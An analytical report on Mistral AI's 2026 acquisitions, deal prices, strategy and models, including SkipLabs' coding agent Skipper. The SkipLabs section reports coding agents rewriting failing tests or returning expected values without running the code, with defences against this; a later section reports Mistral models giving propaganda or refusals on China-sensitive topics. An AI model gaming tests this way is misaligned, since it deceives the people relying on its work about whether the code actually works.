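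Verlaguet developed a second language, Skip, while designing the program that checks Hack's types, because he wanted that program to respond immediately to every change. Skip never caught on inside Facebook as Hack had, according to Amplify Partners' *How SkipLabs is building React for the backend*. Amplify led SkipLabs' $8 million seed round, so it had no reason to exaggerate that setback. After Verlaguet left Facebook, SkipLabs used the language to build an open-source framework, also called Skip, for programmers who work in TypeScript, a popular language for web software.

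On 1 June 2026, five months before the sale, the company launched a coding agent called Skipper. Its engineers came from Facebook, Microsoft and Microsoft Research, among other places, according to SkipLabs (2026). The New Stack's *This coding agent doesn’t want your feedback* (2026) describes how Skipper works. The user describes a backend service, the part of an application that runs on a server. Skipper turns the description into a specification, generates the program and its tests, and runs the result in a container. If the code fails the type checks, Skipper tries up to eight times to fix it. The user does not take part until the service is running.

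### More code than people can review

In most software companies, a colleague reads each change and a server reruns the tests for the whole program. Verlaguet estimates that the tests take about half an hour and that a change takes perhaps two hours to reach users. That delay is tolerable when a programmer submits one or two changes a day, but an agent can produce one every few minutes.

Some teams have responded by ending human review of code. The programmer Simon Willison describes one team whose rules include "Code must not be reviewed by humans", and asks how that can be sensible when language models make "inhuman mistakes".

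Verlaguet told Tech Lead Journal about one such mistake. He had asked a model to split a large file into smaller ones and change nothing else, but it also replaced a union with an intersection, or the reverse (he no longer remembered which). For example, a union would give a discount to customers who are members *or* live in Paris, while an intersection would give it only to members who live in Paris. If the only test customer is a member in Paris, both rules pass. SkipLabs' tests had a similar gap, and a colleague found the error only by reading the code. Nobody had thought to test for this because a person would have copied and pasted the text.

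Agents can also pass a test without solving the problem. Verlaguet has seen them rewrite a test after a few failed attempts, or return the expected value without running the code under test. He recommends using one AI only to judge whether the test is right and another to fix the code without permission to edit the test. A separate tool should confirm that the test reaches the code. This confirmation also requires a check while the program runs, because an agent could put the required call in a branch that never executes.

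### Recomputing only what a change affects

This checking takes time, which SkipLabs tries to reduce with reactive programming. The programmer describes how results depend on inputs, and the system keeps the results up to date, much as a spreadsheet does when someone edits a cell. Skip does this for programs on a server, while React, Facebook's library for building web pages, does it for what appears on the screen.

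For example, an online order might have €20 of goods, 20% tax on the goods and a €5 delivery charge. Four functions calculate the subtotal, the tax, the delivery charge and the total. The first time, the system runs all four functions, stores their results (€20, €4, €5 and €29) and records what each function used. The tax depends on the subtotal, the delivery charge depends on the parcel's weight, and the total depends on the other three results.

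Now the parcel's weight changes. The system has a record that the delivery charge used the weight and the total used the delivery charge, so it recalculates delivery, now €7, and then the total, now €31. It reuses the stored subtotal and tax. If the heavier parcel had still cost €5 to send, the system could have stopped after recalculating delivery, because the total's inputs would not have changed.

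The same method can select which tests to run when an agent changes the code, if the system treats each function's code as another input. The example below adds a function that prints the address label and assumes 20 tests in all.

| Function | Other functions it uses | Its own tests | Tests to rerun if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtotal | None | 4 | 9 |
| Delivery | None | 6 | 8 |
| Tax | Subtotal | 3 | 5 |
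| Total | Subtotal, tax, delivery | 2 | 2 |
| Address label | None | 5 | 5 |

After a change to the delivery function, the system reruns that function's six tests and the two for the total, and skips the other 12. A change to the subtotal requires rerunning nine tests because the tax and the total both use it. In a large program, most changes affect a much smaller share of the tests, though a change to a function that everything uses may affect nearly all of them.

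An agent benefits more than a person from selective testing because it writes, tests and corrects code so often. In a hypothetical case, the full set of tests takes 30 minutes, each correction requires repeating 2% of that testing, and the model needs one minute to write each correction. Eight attempts would take just over four hours with full testing and about 13 minutes with selective testing. A model that wrote twice as fast would save only four minutes in either case, a negligible gain with full testing. This supports Verlaguet's view that validation tools are becoming the bottleneck.

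The agent also has to understand what went wrong. Le Monde Informatique points out that a human developer can interpret a vague error message, while an agent needs one precise enough to correct the code by itself. Verlaguet's team had earlier put a lot of work into making Hack's error messages clear, because Facebook's engineers feared the language would bring back the obscure ones they knew from C++.

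### What the language must guarantee

The system can safely skip a calculation or a test only if it has a record of everything the result depends on. Suppose the delivery function also reads a fuel surcharge from a file, but the system has no record of this. When the surcharge rises, the system still uses the stored €5 and charges the customer too little. It also skips the tests that might have revealed the error.

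A function that changes data elsewhere in the program causes a similar problem. If the subtotal function removed out-of-stock items from the order while adding up the prices, the parcel's weight would depend on whether that function had already run. Amplify Partners explains that a program can safely store a function's result if Skip can guarantee that the function causes no unexpected changes. Skip provides this guarantee by tracking which parts of the program can change and which are stable.

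Ordinary TypeScript gives no such guarantee, so SkipLabs wrote SKJS, its own type checker for the language. SKJS accepts the same syntax but strictly limits how a program uses outside code and changes stored data. It is also designed to be sound, meaning that if it classifies a value as a number, the value will be a number whenever the program runs. Without soundness, the problem with "render" returns, because a tool cannot reliably determine which function the code calls and therefore which tests to rerun.

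SkipLabs also wanted to update programs while they were running. Verlaguet requires an updated program to be in the same state as if it had been restarted from scratch with the new code. Many existing tools can replace code in a running program, but he says developers often cannot tell what state the program is in afterwards.

### What tests, type checks and proofs establish

A test shows what the code does with particular inputs. If the program returns €29 for the order above, the test passes, but the program may still fail on an order with a refund or no goods. More tests reduce the risk but don't cover every possible order.

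A sound type check covers every order but proves much less about each one. It can show that the total is always a number, but it would accept a function that subtracts the tax instead of adding it, because the result is still a number.

SkipLabs had also started work on abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges instead of single values. If the goods cost between €0 and €100 and delivery between €5 and €10, the total must be between €5 and €110. The tool can therefore rule out a negative total for all such orders without running the program on any of them. It cannot show that the total is right for a particular order.

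A formal proof can show that the total equals the goods plus tax and delivery for every valid order. Someone has to state that property mathematically and write a proof, and a program called a proof checker then verifies each step. Proofs usually take more work than tests, and changing the code may require a new proof.

Mistral was already developing models to help with this work. It introduced Leanstral, its model for machine-checked proofs, on 16 March 2026 and Leanstral 1.5 on 2 July. In the March announcement, Mistral presented the model as a foundation for "trustworthy vibe-coding". Vibe coding means having AI write a program from a description, often without reading the code closely. A proof checker is useful here because it rejects an invalid proof no matter how convincing the model's explanation sounds.

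Leanstral and SkipLabs' tools could complement each other. An agent might run quick type checks and selected tests on every attempt, and write proofs only for the small parts of a program where an error would do the most harm, such as those that move money. Mistral has not announced such a combination.

### What existed and what Mistral has promised

At the time of the sale, SkipLabs had Skipper and the Skip framework, which was already free to use. Verlaguet told Tech Lead Journal that the company had built SKJS, but told The New Stack that it still needed work before it could become the default. Skipper launched without the ability to update a running service when the user changed the specification. Verlaguet predicted that within the next five years, validated changes would go live in under 100 milliseconds.

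Mistral's own plans are much less specific. It intends to develop checks suited to coding agents and build more of them into code generation. Le Monde Informatique reports that Mistral gave no product list, timetable or technical details of how it would integrate SkipLabs. Mistral appears to have released nothing from the Language team in the month after the purchase.

Skipper's future is also unclear. It used Anthropic's Claude models by default, and Mistral is unlikely to want to keep promoting them. Replacing them should be technically simple, since Verlaguet designed Skipper to work with several models and told The New Stack that "we treat the models as a commodity". But the results might change, because a weaker model would need more attempts or fail more often.

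### Wrong specifications and reluctant programmers

Even a flawless checker can only compare the code with what someone asked for. Suppose a shop's prices already include tax, but its manager forgets to tell Skipper. Skipper might add 20% again and write tests that expect the higher total. The code would pass those tests and overcharge every customer. Since Skipper derives both the program and the tests from one description, the same omission or misreading can affect both. A second AI judging the tests would help with misreadings, but it could not supply a fact the manager left out.

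Programmers may also reject the tools. Facebook's engineers worried that they couldn't abandon Hack once they adopted it, so Verlaguet's team built tools to remove the types and turn the code back into ordinary PHP. The team also automated much of the conversion to Hack. Even so, Verlaguet spent as much as a year persuading engineers that Hack's checker was of little use unless they added types to their code.

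With SKJS, Verlaguet hoped to avoid this problem by having AI use it instead of people. He thought people would find its restrictions painful, whereas an agent can keep revising the code until it complies. He chose TypeScript partly because AI models already write it well. But developers still have to accept the result. They can read Skipper's code and take over its maintenance, but once they edit it, SkipLabs' checking system no longer works as intended. Verlaguet called handing over control "a huge ask" and expected most developers to refuse.

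That would be a serious obstacle for Mistral if it tried to sell Skipper's approach unchanged. A bank that uses Vibe probably has years of code in several languages and cannot let an agent rewrite it all under SKJS's rules. The Language team may find it easier to add faster checks and clearer error messages for languages customers already use. Despite its name, the team seems unlikely to start with a new programming language, since Verlaguet told Tech Lead Journal that it was too early to design one for AI.

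## What Mistral paid and which deals closed

Mistral gave a rough price for Pimento, "several million euros", and no figures for Koyeb or Emmi. The reported prices for the three companies total as much as €367 million, about 90% of it for Emmi. Journalists obtained these prices from documents and unnamed sources, so the table also includes a rating of the evidence.

| Company | Announced in 2026 | Staff | Reported price | Form of payment | Closed? | Evidence for the price |
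|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koyeb | 17 February | 13 or 16 | About €24.3 million | Unclear | Almost certainly | Press estimate, possibly based on filings |
| Emmi AI | 19 May | More than 30 | About €300 million, or up to €330 million | Cash and shares, probably mostly shares | Almost certainly | Unnamed sources and documents, via the press |
| Pimento | 21 September | Unknown | €3.8 million or €12.7 million | €3.6 million in cash and the rest in new shares | Probably | Detailed but second-hand |
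| New Material | Mid-October | Unknown | None | Unknown | Unclear | None |
| SkipLabs | 6 November | 6 | None | Unknown | Unclear | None |

Mistral's latest known purchase is SkipLabs, which Le Monde Informatique covered on 6 November. Companies seldom publicise failed talks, so Mistral may have pursued other targets after Davos.

### The prices of Koyeb and Emmi

On the day of the Koyeb announcement, Reuters' *France's AI company Mistral buys cloud service startup Koyeb* (2026) gave the price as "an undisclosed amount". Three months later, French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid* gave an estimated valuation of €24.3 million. That figure may be firmer than an estimate, because French Tech Journal's *Breaking Down Mistral AI's Bargain Acquihire Of Koyeb* reports that disclosures after February revealed both the amount and the structure of the deal.

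Mistral paid about €1.5 million per person if Koyeb had 16 people, as Reuters' count of 13 employees and three founders implies. The team did not receive all of the money, because Koyeb's financial shareholders, including the investment firms Serena and Isai, sold their shares along with the founders, according to Chambers' *Walter Billet advised Koyeb's founders and financial shareholders*.

Published accounts of Emmi's price agree on its rough size. French Tech Journal's sources put it close to €300 million in cash and shares, though the headline gives "+€300M", which suggests slightly more. Startupbusiness' *European AI hub*, drawing on the Austrian broadcaster ORF, reported rumours of a price in the hundreds of millions, mostly through a share swap. The news site Sifted reported a price of up to €330 million, citing documents it had seen. Kitson gives an estimate of €330 million.

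The €330 million for Emmi is an upper limit, which usually means that part of the price depends on later events, such as the founders staying for several years or the business meeting a target. If the sellers miss such conditions, Mistral will pay less. The accounts may share a source, so their agreement is weaker support than three separate confirmations.

Mistral paid €330 million for Emmi, 22 times what Emmi had raised in its only known funding round thirteen months earlier. That is a little under €11 million per employee, about seven times the figure for Koyeb. Mistral must have put a high value on Emmi's models, its specialists' reputation or the industrial contracts it hoped to win with them, because a need for more engineers cannot explain a difference that large.

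Emmi accounts for 90% of the total, or 91% using the lower prices for Emmi and Pimento. The missing prices could change that share more, but probably not by much. If Mistral paid as much per person for SkipLabs as for Emmi, SkipLabs's six engineers cost about €66 million, and Emmi would still account for three-quarters of the total. At Koyeb's price per person, they cost about €9 million.

Mistral's spending on acquisitions is modest by the standards of the AI industry in 2026. Nvidia bought Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, for $12.9 billion in early September, according to Paquette and Rees. That is about 30 times the total reported for Mistral's purchases.

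### How payment in shares works

A buyer that pays in shares issues new ones to the target's owners in exchange for theirs, so it spends no cash. This suited Mistral in May 2026. It planned to spend about a billion euros on computing that year and had last sold shares to investors eight months earlier. Paying €330 million in cash would have used almost a fifth of what it raised in that sale.

The existing owners bear the cost, because each now holds a smaller percentage of the company. For example, a 10% stake in Mistral is worth €1.17 billion at the 2025 valuation of €11.7 billion. If Mistral pays the full €330 million in new shares at that valuation, the stake falls to 9.73%. But if Emmi is worth its price, owning it raises Mistral's value to €12.03 billion, so the stake is still worth €1.17 billion.

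If Emmi turns out to be worthless, the investor's stake is worth €1.14 billion, a loss of about €32 million. The loss would have been €33 million if Mistral had paid in cash. Paying in shares makes the loss slightly smaller because Emmi's former owners would hold 2.7% of Mistral and bear that part of the loss.

Sellers who take Mistral shares gain if the company grows, and they can often postpone tax on the sale until they sell those shares. Buyers also like to release shares in stages to employees who stay, which is useful when they are buying a company largely for its staff. It isn't known whether Mistral set such terms.

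Sellers who received Mistral shares cannot easily turn them into money because the company is unlisted. Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, said in September that the company was not discussing an IPO, Landauro and Howcroft reported. Until Mistral goes public, sellers need its consent or a private buyer, and usually both.

Valuing the sellers' shares at the price in the last funding round can also overstate what the sellers received. Investors in funding rounds usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back first if the company is sold at a low price. Employees and the owners of acquired companies often receive ordinary shares without that protection.

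Serena, an investor in both Koyeb and Emmi, sold its stakes in the two young companies to Mistral within about three months of each other. If it took shares as payment for either, it exchanged a risky holding in a small company for a stake in Mistral.

### Could Emmi's package be worth €1 billion?

A claim has also circulated that Emmi's sellers could eventually receive about €1 billion. Mistral's valuation had not risen enough by September 2026 to produce that amount.

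The September round valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, including €3 billion of new money. Excluding that money, the company was worth about €18 billion, 54% more than the €11.7 billion of a year earlier. Each share gained less than that if Mistral issued other shares in the meantime, for example to employees or to pay for acquisitions. If the number of shares had grown by 5%, each would have gained about 47%.

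The table shows the most generous case, in which the price was the full €330 million, Mistral valued the shares it handed over at the 2025 price, and each share then gained the whole 54%.

| Part of the price paid in shares | Cash received | Value of the package in September |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €165 million | €419 million |
| 75% | €83 million | €463 million |
| 100% | None | €508 million |

Even the last row is barely half of €1 billion. For an all-share package to reach €1 billion, Mistral's shares would have to almost double again, which implies a company valuation of about €41 billion. If the sellers took half in cash, Mistral would have to be worth about €69 billion. Otherwise, the package could reach €1 billion only if it included awards on top of the reported price, such as shares for employees who stay. No published account of the price mentions such awards.

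Starting from the 2025 share price may also overstate the sellers' gain. On 12 June, less than four weeks after the Emmi announcement, *Mistral in talks to raise at €20bn valuation, reports say* (Leprince-Ringuet, 2026) described early discussions with investors about the €3 billion round. Mistral's negotiators may already have expected a higher valuation when they agreed terms with Emmi, and so asked for a higher share price. If so, the sellers received fewer shares and gained less in September.

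If Mistral did use the 2025 price, paying in shares saved cash but was expensive in hindsight. A €330 million purchase in May would have diluted existing owners by 2.7%, compared with 1.8% at September's price.

### Two prices for Pimento

Pimento is the smallest of the three purchases with a reported price, and the only one with a published breakdown. Paquette and Rees first put the price at about €3.8 million. The next day Sifted reported €12.7 million in cash and shares, based on documents it had reviewed. Dina noted that Mistral had confirmed neither figure and that the lower one might leave out shares.

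According to Kitson, Mistral paid €3.6 million in cash for 48% of Pimento and issued 244,786 new shares for the rest, bringing the total to €12.7 million. The cash amount is close to Paquette and Rees's figure, so their source may have counted only the cash. Mistral's phrase, "several million euros", also fits the cash amount better than the total.

Kitson attributes the terms to Konsulteer, and his article is credited to the Dutch trade publication Emerce, so the terms had been relayed through several sources. But a number as exact as 244,786 probably comes from a legal document, since a French company that issues new shares has to register the increase in its capital.

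Subtracting the cash from the total leaves €9.1 million for the shares, or about €37 each. On that basis, the owners who took shares received €9.1 million for 52% of Pimento, which values the whole company at €17.5 million. The owners who took cash received €3.6 million for 48%, which values it at €7.5 million. It is unclear why payment in shares was worth 2.3 times as much as payment in cash for the same stake.

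One explanation is that Pimento's investors wanted cash and a quick exit. They included Partech, Cygni Capital, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and about twenty individuals, none of whom was going to work on Vibe. The founders were joining Mistral, which wanted the team more than the business, so some of their shares may be a reward for staying. If the investors did sell the 48%, they got back slightly more than the €3 million Pimento raised in its seed round.

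Alternatively, €37 may overstate what the shares were worth to the people who got them. The two groups would have sold at the same valuation only if a Mistral share was worth about €16, or 43% of that price. Ordinary shares in an unlisted company sell at a discount to preferred ones, but 57% would be a large discount for a company that had raised €3 billion two weeks earlier.

The two sides may also have agreed on the number of shares before Mistral's valuation rose. If €37 is the price from the September round, the equivalent price in 2025 was about €24. At that price, the 244,786 shares would have been worth €5.9 million, which would value Pimento at €11.4 million. This would reduce the gap with the cash price but not eliminate it.

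A combination of these is plausible, but the published figures cannot settle the question. The contribution agreement might, because it records what each side hands over when a French company issues new shares in exchange for another company's. The dilution is negligible either way, since shares worth €9.1 million are about 0.04% of a company valued at €21 billion.

The total also looks less extravagant beside Mistral's own valuation. Pimento cost €12.7 million, about 17 times its 2025 operating revenue of €730,000. In September, investors valued Mistral at more than 24 times the $1 billion of annual recurring revenue it hoped to reach by the end of the year. A company valued at such a multiple can pay a high price in shares for a smaller business and still give up little of its equity.

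### Which deals have closed

Mistral announced that it had signed agreements to buy Koyeb and Emmi, but did not say that either deal had closed. The law firm for Koyeb's sellers wrote only that the sellers had "concluded an agreement" to sell their shares and that the team would soon join Mistral, according to Chambers. DORDA, which advised Emmi and its three founders on the sale, described its work without giving a closing date.

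Both purchases had almost certainly closed by September. Mistral had built Koyeb's technology into one of its own products by May, and more than 30 people from Emmi were working for Mistral by September. A buyer does not normally take over a target's staff and software before it owns the company. The exact closing dates are less clear. Koyeb's employees were due to start in March, according to Techzine, and Emmi's in May, which suggests that neither deal took long to close.

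On 21 September, Paquette and Rees wrote that Mistral was about to complete its purchase of Pimento. Two days later, Dina wrote that Mistral had acquired the company, although the staff had yet to move. Kitson's wording does not make clear whether Mistral had issued the 244,786 shares. If it had, the sale had closed, because a buyer normally hands over its shares when it receives the target's.

The evidence that a deal closed is weakest for the two most recent acquisitions. FrenchWeb reported that New Material had announced its own acquisition, and Le Monde Informatique described SkipLabs as joining Mistral. Both purchases are small enough that they could have closed at signing, but neither report confirms that they did.

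### The debt and the September round

Mistral raised far more money in 2026 than it spent on acquisitions. Early in the year it borrowed $830 million (about €714 million at September's exchange rate) for the first stage of its data-centre construction, as Leprince-Ringuet reported. Lenders usually restrict how such loans can be used, so Mistral probably could not have bought companies with this one, but it did free up more of Mistral's other money.

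On 8 September Mistral announced the €3 billion round, in which new and existing investors bought about 14% of the company. Samsung Electronics led it with the investment firm PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund, which EQT manages. The other new investors included Advent, BlackRock and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg.

The €3 billion round was larger than all of Mistral's earlier rounds combined. Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, lists four earlier rounds of €105 million, €385 million, €600 million and €1.7 billion. The five rounds total €5.79 billion. Adding the debt gives €6.5 billion, which matches Leprince-Ringuet's total. The reported price of the acquisitions is less than 6% of that.

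The cash cost was lower still, at about €193 million if Mistral paid for Koyeb entirely in cash, for half of Emmi in cash and for Pimento on the reported terms. That is roughly a fifth of its planned capital spending for the year. If shares made up most of Emmi's price, as ORF reported, the cash cost was below €193 million.

Mistral AI's announcement of the round puts research first among the uses for the money, followed by more computing capacity for training, more infrastructure, and faster commercial and international growth. It does not list acquisitions. Bergqvist also told Landauro and Howcroft that the money would go into Mistral's models and frontier research. Buying companies could still count as commercial growth, the announcement does not rule it out, and a company does not keep its investors' money in separate accounts for each purpose.

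The round came too late to pay for most of the purchases, at least up front. Mistral agreed to buy Koyeb almost seven months before it announced the round, and Emmi almost four months before. Any cash due when those deals closed must have come from earlier funding or from sales, though later instalments could come from the new money. Mistral confirmed the Pimento purchase thirteen days after the round, but €3.6 million is about 0.1% of what it had just raised.

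The round made future purchases easier. Mistral has more cash, and at September's valuation it can pay the same price with about 35% fewer shares than a year earlier. It has not yet used these advantages for a purchase known to be close to Emmi's size.

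## How the acquisitions fit Mistral's growth strategy

Mistral AI tells large companies and governments that they can use AI without giving up control of it. When it announced its September funding round, it divided that control into four parts: data stay inside the customer's organisation, the customer can alter the models, the computing is private and predictable, and the customer can audit the finished systems. Mistral calls this sovereign AI. To provide it, the company sells everything from models to finished products and sends expert staff to fit the system to each client.

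Mistral exaggerates when it claims that nobody else in the world is building such a stack. Alibaba has also published open-weight models, runs a large cloud and sells software on top. But a European ministry trying to depend less on foreign suppliers is unlikely to choose a Chinese one.

### How each part earns money

On 12 May 2026, Mensch described the business in detail, under oath, to a French parliamentary committee investigating the country's dependence on foreign technology. The transcript is the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026).

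Customers who use models on Mistral's machines pay by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. For one model, Mensch quoted €1 per million input tokens and €3 per million output tokens. He estimated that an employee working with AI agents needs about 10 million tokens a day, which comes to €30 a day or roughly €10,000 a year. A company with 1,000 such employees would pay about €10 million a year.

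Customers who run Mistral's software on their own machines pay for the chips and electricity. Mistral charges them a licence fee, plus a fee for the staff who adapt the system to their business.

Renting out computing requires the most money up front. Mensch estimated that one gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and brings in about $20 billion a year in sales. That is a gross margin (the share of sales left after direct costs) of about 50%. The estimate assumes a scale that Mistral does not expect to reach for several years.

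He also told the committee that a small company should start with AI, where margins are high, and add hosting, databases and virtual machines later, because one that starts with those low-margin services will never grow large. Koyeb fits this plan because its software runs virtual machines, one of the services Mistral meant to add later, and Mistral bought that software instead of developing its own.

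The other purchases could raise revenue in different ways. The teams from Pimento and SkipLabs could help people trust Vibe with longer tasks, which will use more tokens. Emmi's physics models give Mistral something new to license. New Material's designers add to the service business, but much of their work may never count toward annual recurring revenue (ARR) because fees for single projects do not recur.

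### Three explanations for the purchases

Given Mistral's strategy, the acquisitions seem intended to fill gaps in a single stack. Mistral may instead be using them to become an industrial specialist, or mainly to recruit scarce teams. The table compares the five deals with each explanation.

| Purchase | Fills a gap in the stack | Makes Mistral an industrial specialist | Mainly recruits a team |
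|---|---|---|---|
| Koyeb | Yes | No | Partly, but Mistral also used the software |
| Emmi AI | Weakly, since it adds a new kind of model | Yes | Partly, but Mistral also got models and data |
| Pimento | Partly, through work on Vibe | No | Yes |
| New Material | Partly, through tools for customers | Slightly, since it had worked for the car industry | Yes |
| SkipLabs | Yes, if the planned tools appear | No | Yes |

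Koyeb is the best example of an acquisition that filled a gap. Mistral had chips and models but no outside customers on its cloud, and it needed software to share the chips among such customers. *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, Asplund's analysis from the research firm Sacra, likewise treats Koyeb as one part of a package of models, tools and European computing.

Almost any software company could fill a gap in a stack that runs from servers to a legal department's contract software, so a stricter test is whether Mistral's existing products lacked something important without the purchase. The SkipLabs purchase meets this test because Vibe writes code faster than people can check it. Mensch told the committee that Mistral's own engineers now direct agents that write code instead of writing it themselves, so the company has this problem too. The Emmi purchase does not meet the test, since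 neither Vibe nor the cloud needed a model of airflow to work. Pimento's advertising software fits worst, though Mistral seems to have wanted only the people who made it.

The case for seeing Mistral as an industrial specialist rests almost entirely on Emmi. That purchase accounts for about 90% of the reported purchase prices, and Mensch had singled out heavy manufacturing in Davos. Manufacturers also helped lead Mistral's last two funding rounds, ASML in 2025 and Samsung in 2026. But the three purchases after Emmi had little to do with factories. A week before announcing the Emmi deal, Mensch gave the committee a list of French customers that included the state's digital directorate, the employment agency France Travail and BNP Paribas, as well as the carmaker Stellantis. And when Mistral released its largest model in October, it promoted the model for programming, finance and understanding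 images, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026). Mistral paid a lot to add industry to a business that already served banks and public bodies.

Recruitment best explains the Pimento, New Material and SkipLabs acquisitions. Mistral assigned all three teams to new work and has not promised to keep selling any product they brought. The value of the acquired teams cannot lie in their size, though. Koyeb, Emmi and SkipLabs together had just over 50 people. Mistral grew from 100 employees in September 2024 to 1,000 in May 2026, an average of 45 a month, so those three companies added little more than a normal month's hiring.

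Mistral was buying expertise it had little of. Mensch told the committee that about ten designers worked on how people interact with its systems. Even a small studio such as New Material could noticeably enlarge that group.

The explanations overlap, because a company can recruit a team to fill a gap. This describes the three latest deals reasonably well, but not the Emmi deal, in which Mistral paid up to €11 million per employee and built a new line of business around the purchase.

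### The criticism that Mistral has changed its trade

Critics were already asking in the spring whether Mistral still belonged among the companies developing frontier models, the most capable ones. Szczepanski (2026) wrote in *Mistral AI* that the company was turning "its relative lack of power compared to industry leaders" into a commercial advantage by concentrating on integration, local deployment and control of data. In June, Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* said Mistral had clearly fallen far behind in developing models but might find its market elsewhere. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, from August, attributed Mistral's lag to a shortage of computing power and money.

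The September funding round prompted a sharper version of the argument in an unsigned FW.MEDIA editorial, *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026), which said of Mistral that "the name has not changed, but the trade has". A research laboratory needs scientists, data and computing time, while an infrastructure company must also find land, secure electricity, install thousands of GPUs and replace them before they are out of date. The editorial argues that each added layer enlarges Mistral's market but also brings more costs, competitors and dependencies.

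With these acquisitions, Mistral competes in more fields than most companies with about 1,000 employees. Koyeb's software puts it in competition with the large cloud companies, and Emmi's models with Siemens and Nvidia, although Mistral depends on Nvidia for chips. Its coding agents and consulting also compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Cohere, a Canadian company that also sells sovereign AI, has kept to a narrower plan. It has added an agent platform to its models, but it installs its products on customers' existing clouds and has not built its own. Asplund puts Cohere's ARR at $240 million in 2025, up 287% in a year. Mistral's ARR reached $400 million before its cloud had any outside customers, and most of its customers still run its models on their own systems. Companies can evidently sell sovereign AI without providing the full stack. Mistral is betting that customers will want more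 computing than they can run themselves, and that suppliers of that computing will earn more from each customer.

### Whether infrastructure pays for research

Mensch's answer to such criticism is that the other businesses pay for the models. He told the committee that the 50% margin on hosting makes research possible, especially model training, which is extremely expensive. He also said Mistral was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026.

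Mensch's argument describes what Mistral hopes to become, since its earnings do not yet cover its research. At a 50% margin, Mistral would need €2 billion of annual sales to cover that research budget, more than twice its ARR target for the end of the year. Steady growth towards the target would bring in roughly $660 million of revenue in 2026. A 50% margin on that would leave about €280 million, a little over a quarter of the research budget, before paying for sales staff and administration. Software licences may earn more than 50%, but custom projects and a cloud far smaller than one gigawatt probably earn less. For now, investors pay for most of the research.

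Mistral has not sacrificed research for acquisitions so far. *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Mensch as saying that the aim of the September round was to train "bigger and faster models". That is a change of emphasis from Davos, where he was wary of spending billions on training.

Some of the purchases may also help with training. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. Mensch told the committee that Mistral had moved from human annotators towards software environments that run each attempt and judge the result, for example by executing the code an agent has written. He also mentioned simulation programs, whose results can teach a model some physics. Koyeb's sandboxes could run thousands of attempts at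 once, SkipLabs' methods could shorten the tests, and Emmi's staff know how to produce simulations in bulk. Mistral has not announced any of these uses, but they would weaken the claim that the deals drew it away from research.

### Where Mistral's models stand

Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. The model has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. This reduces computation, but a server still has to hold all the parameters in memory. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, more than any single GPU can store. Customers therefore need a server with several GPUs to run such a model in their own data centres, and those without one have a reason to rent Mistral's.

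Lellouche (2026), in *Mistral relance la France dans la course à l'IA*, described Large 4 as a comeback after months of criticism that Mistral was falling behind American and Chinese developers. An outside ranking partly supports this view. According to Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, Large 4 put France third in the world for the intelligence of its frontier models, behind the United States and China.

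Third place among countries is less impressive than it sounds, because the United States and China each have several leading developers and Mistral could rank much lower by company. The ranking also doesn't show how far Mistral is behind, though the company's own preliminary results give some indication. FrenchWeb reports that they showed Large 4 competing with Chinese open-weight models on several tasks but falling short of the best American systems.

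Two days after the release, Mensch said on French radio that Mistral was "only a few months" from catching up with the American companies, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He credited the progress to much more computing power and expected big improvements in mathematics. To catch up, Mistral would have to improve faster than rivals with far more money.

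The gap may matter less to Mistral's customers than to its critics. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand argue in *La Machine #88* that benchmark scores alone will not decide Europe's AI future, and that the American race is exposing large technology companies to financial risk. They see Mistral as betting on sovereign computing, inference and a choice of models. This is persuasive for a bank that wants to search its own contracts, which many models can do, but less so for coding agents, because a weaker model makes more mistakes and needs more attempts. Vibe competes in that market, and SkipLabs' tools can catch some of the mistakes but cannot make the model more capable.

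### A different objection to the sovereignty claim

Since August, Mistral has also hosted the Chinese model GLM. TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026) treats this as a step from only making models to also supplying infrastructure. The writer Tristan Mendès France objects that the companies spreading Chinese models in Europe are "those who present themselves as a sovereign alternative".

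Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, asked models offered by Mistral and other European suppliers about subjects sensitive for Beijing, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and collected more than 4,400 answers. He classed 64% of GLM's answers in Chinese and 47% of those in English as propaganda or refusals. Mistral's own Medium model denied the existence of the camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but never in French or English. Mistral Large 4 refused to write a tribute in Chinese to the victims of Tiananmen, sometimes citing Chinese law.

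The French and English comparison for Medium is based on only ten answers, and few of Mistral's customers are likely to work in Chinese. GLM's result in English is more troubling because customers may well use it in that language. Mistral can reply that open weights let customers retrain a model they distrust, but customers have to notice the problem first, and running the model in France doesn't reveal it.

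### Growth since January

Mistral has given few figures for its growth in 2026, and most of them repeat a target. The table converts the euro figure at September's exchange rate.

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | €300 million (about $350 million) | ARR reported by Mistral |
| January 2026 | $400 million | ARR estimated by Asplund |
| February 2026 | More than $400 million | Annualised run rate given by Mensch |
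| May 2026 | "1 billion" by the end of the year | Target given to the committee as revenue, with no currency |
| September 2026 | $1 billion by the end of the year | ARR target, which the finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, called on track |

The target has not changed since Davos. Mensch described it to the committee in the same loose terms, but it is still best understood as ARR, not as sales booked during 2026.

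To reach the target through steady growth, ARR would have to rise by almost 9% a month. At that rate, it would have been about $720 million at the end of August, shortly before Bergqvist said the company was on track. He gave Landauro and Howcroft no current figure, and he may have been counting on signed contracts that had not yet started.

The growth rate gives some reason for caution. ARR had grown about twentyfold in the year to January, but if the September 2025 figure uses the same definition, nearly all of that growth came before the autumn. From September to January, ARR rose only about 15%, or 3% to 4% a month. Mistral would have had to more than double that pace.

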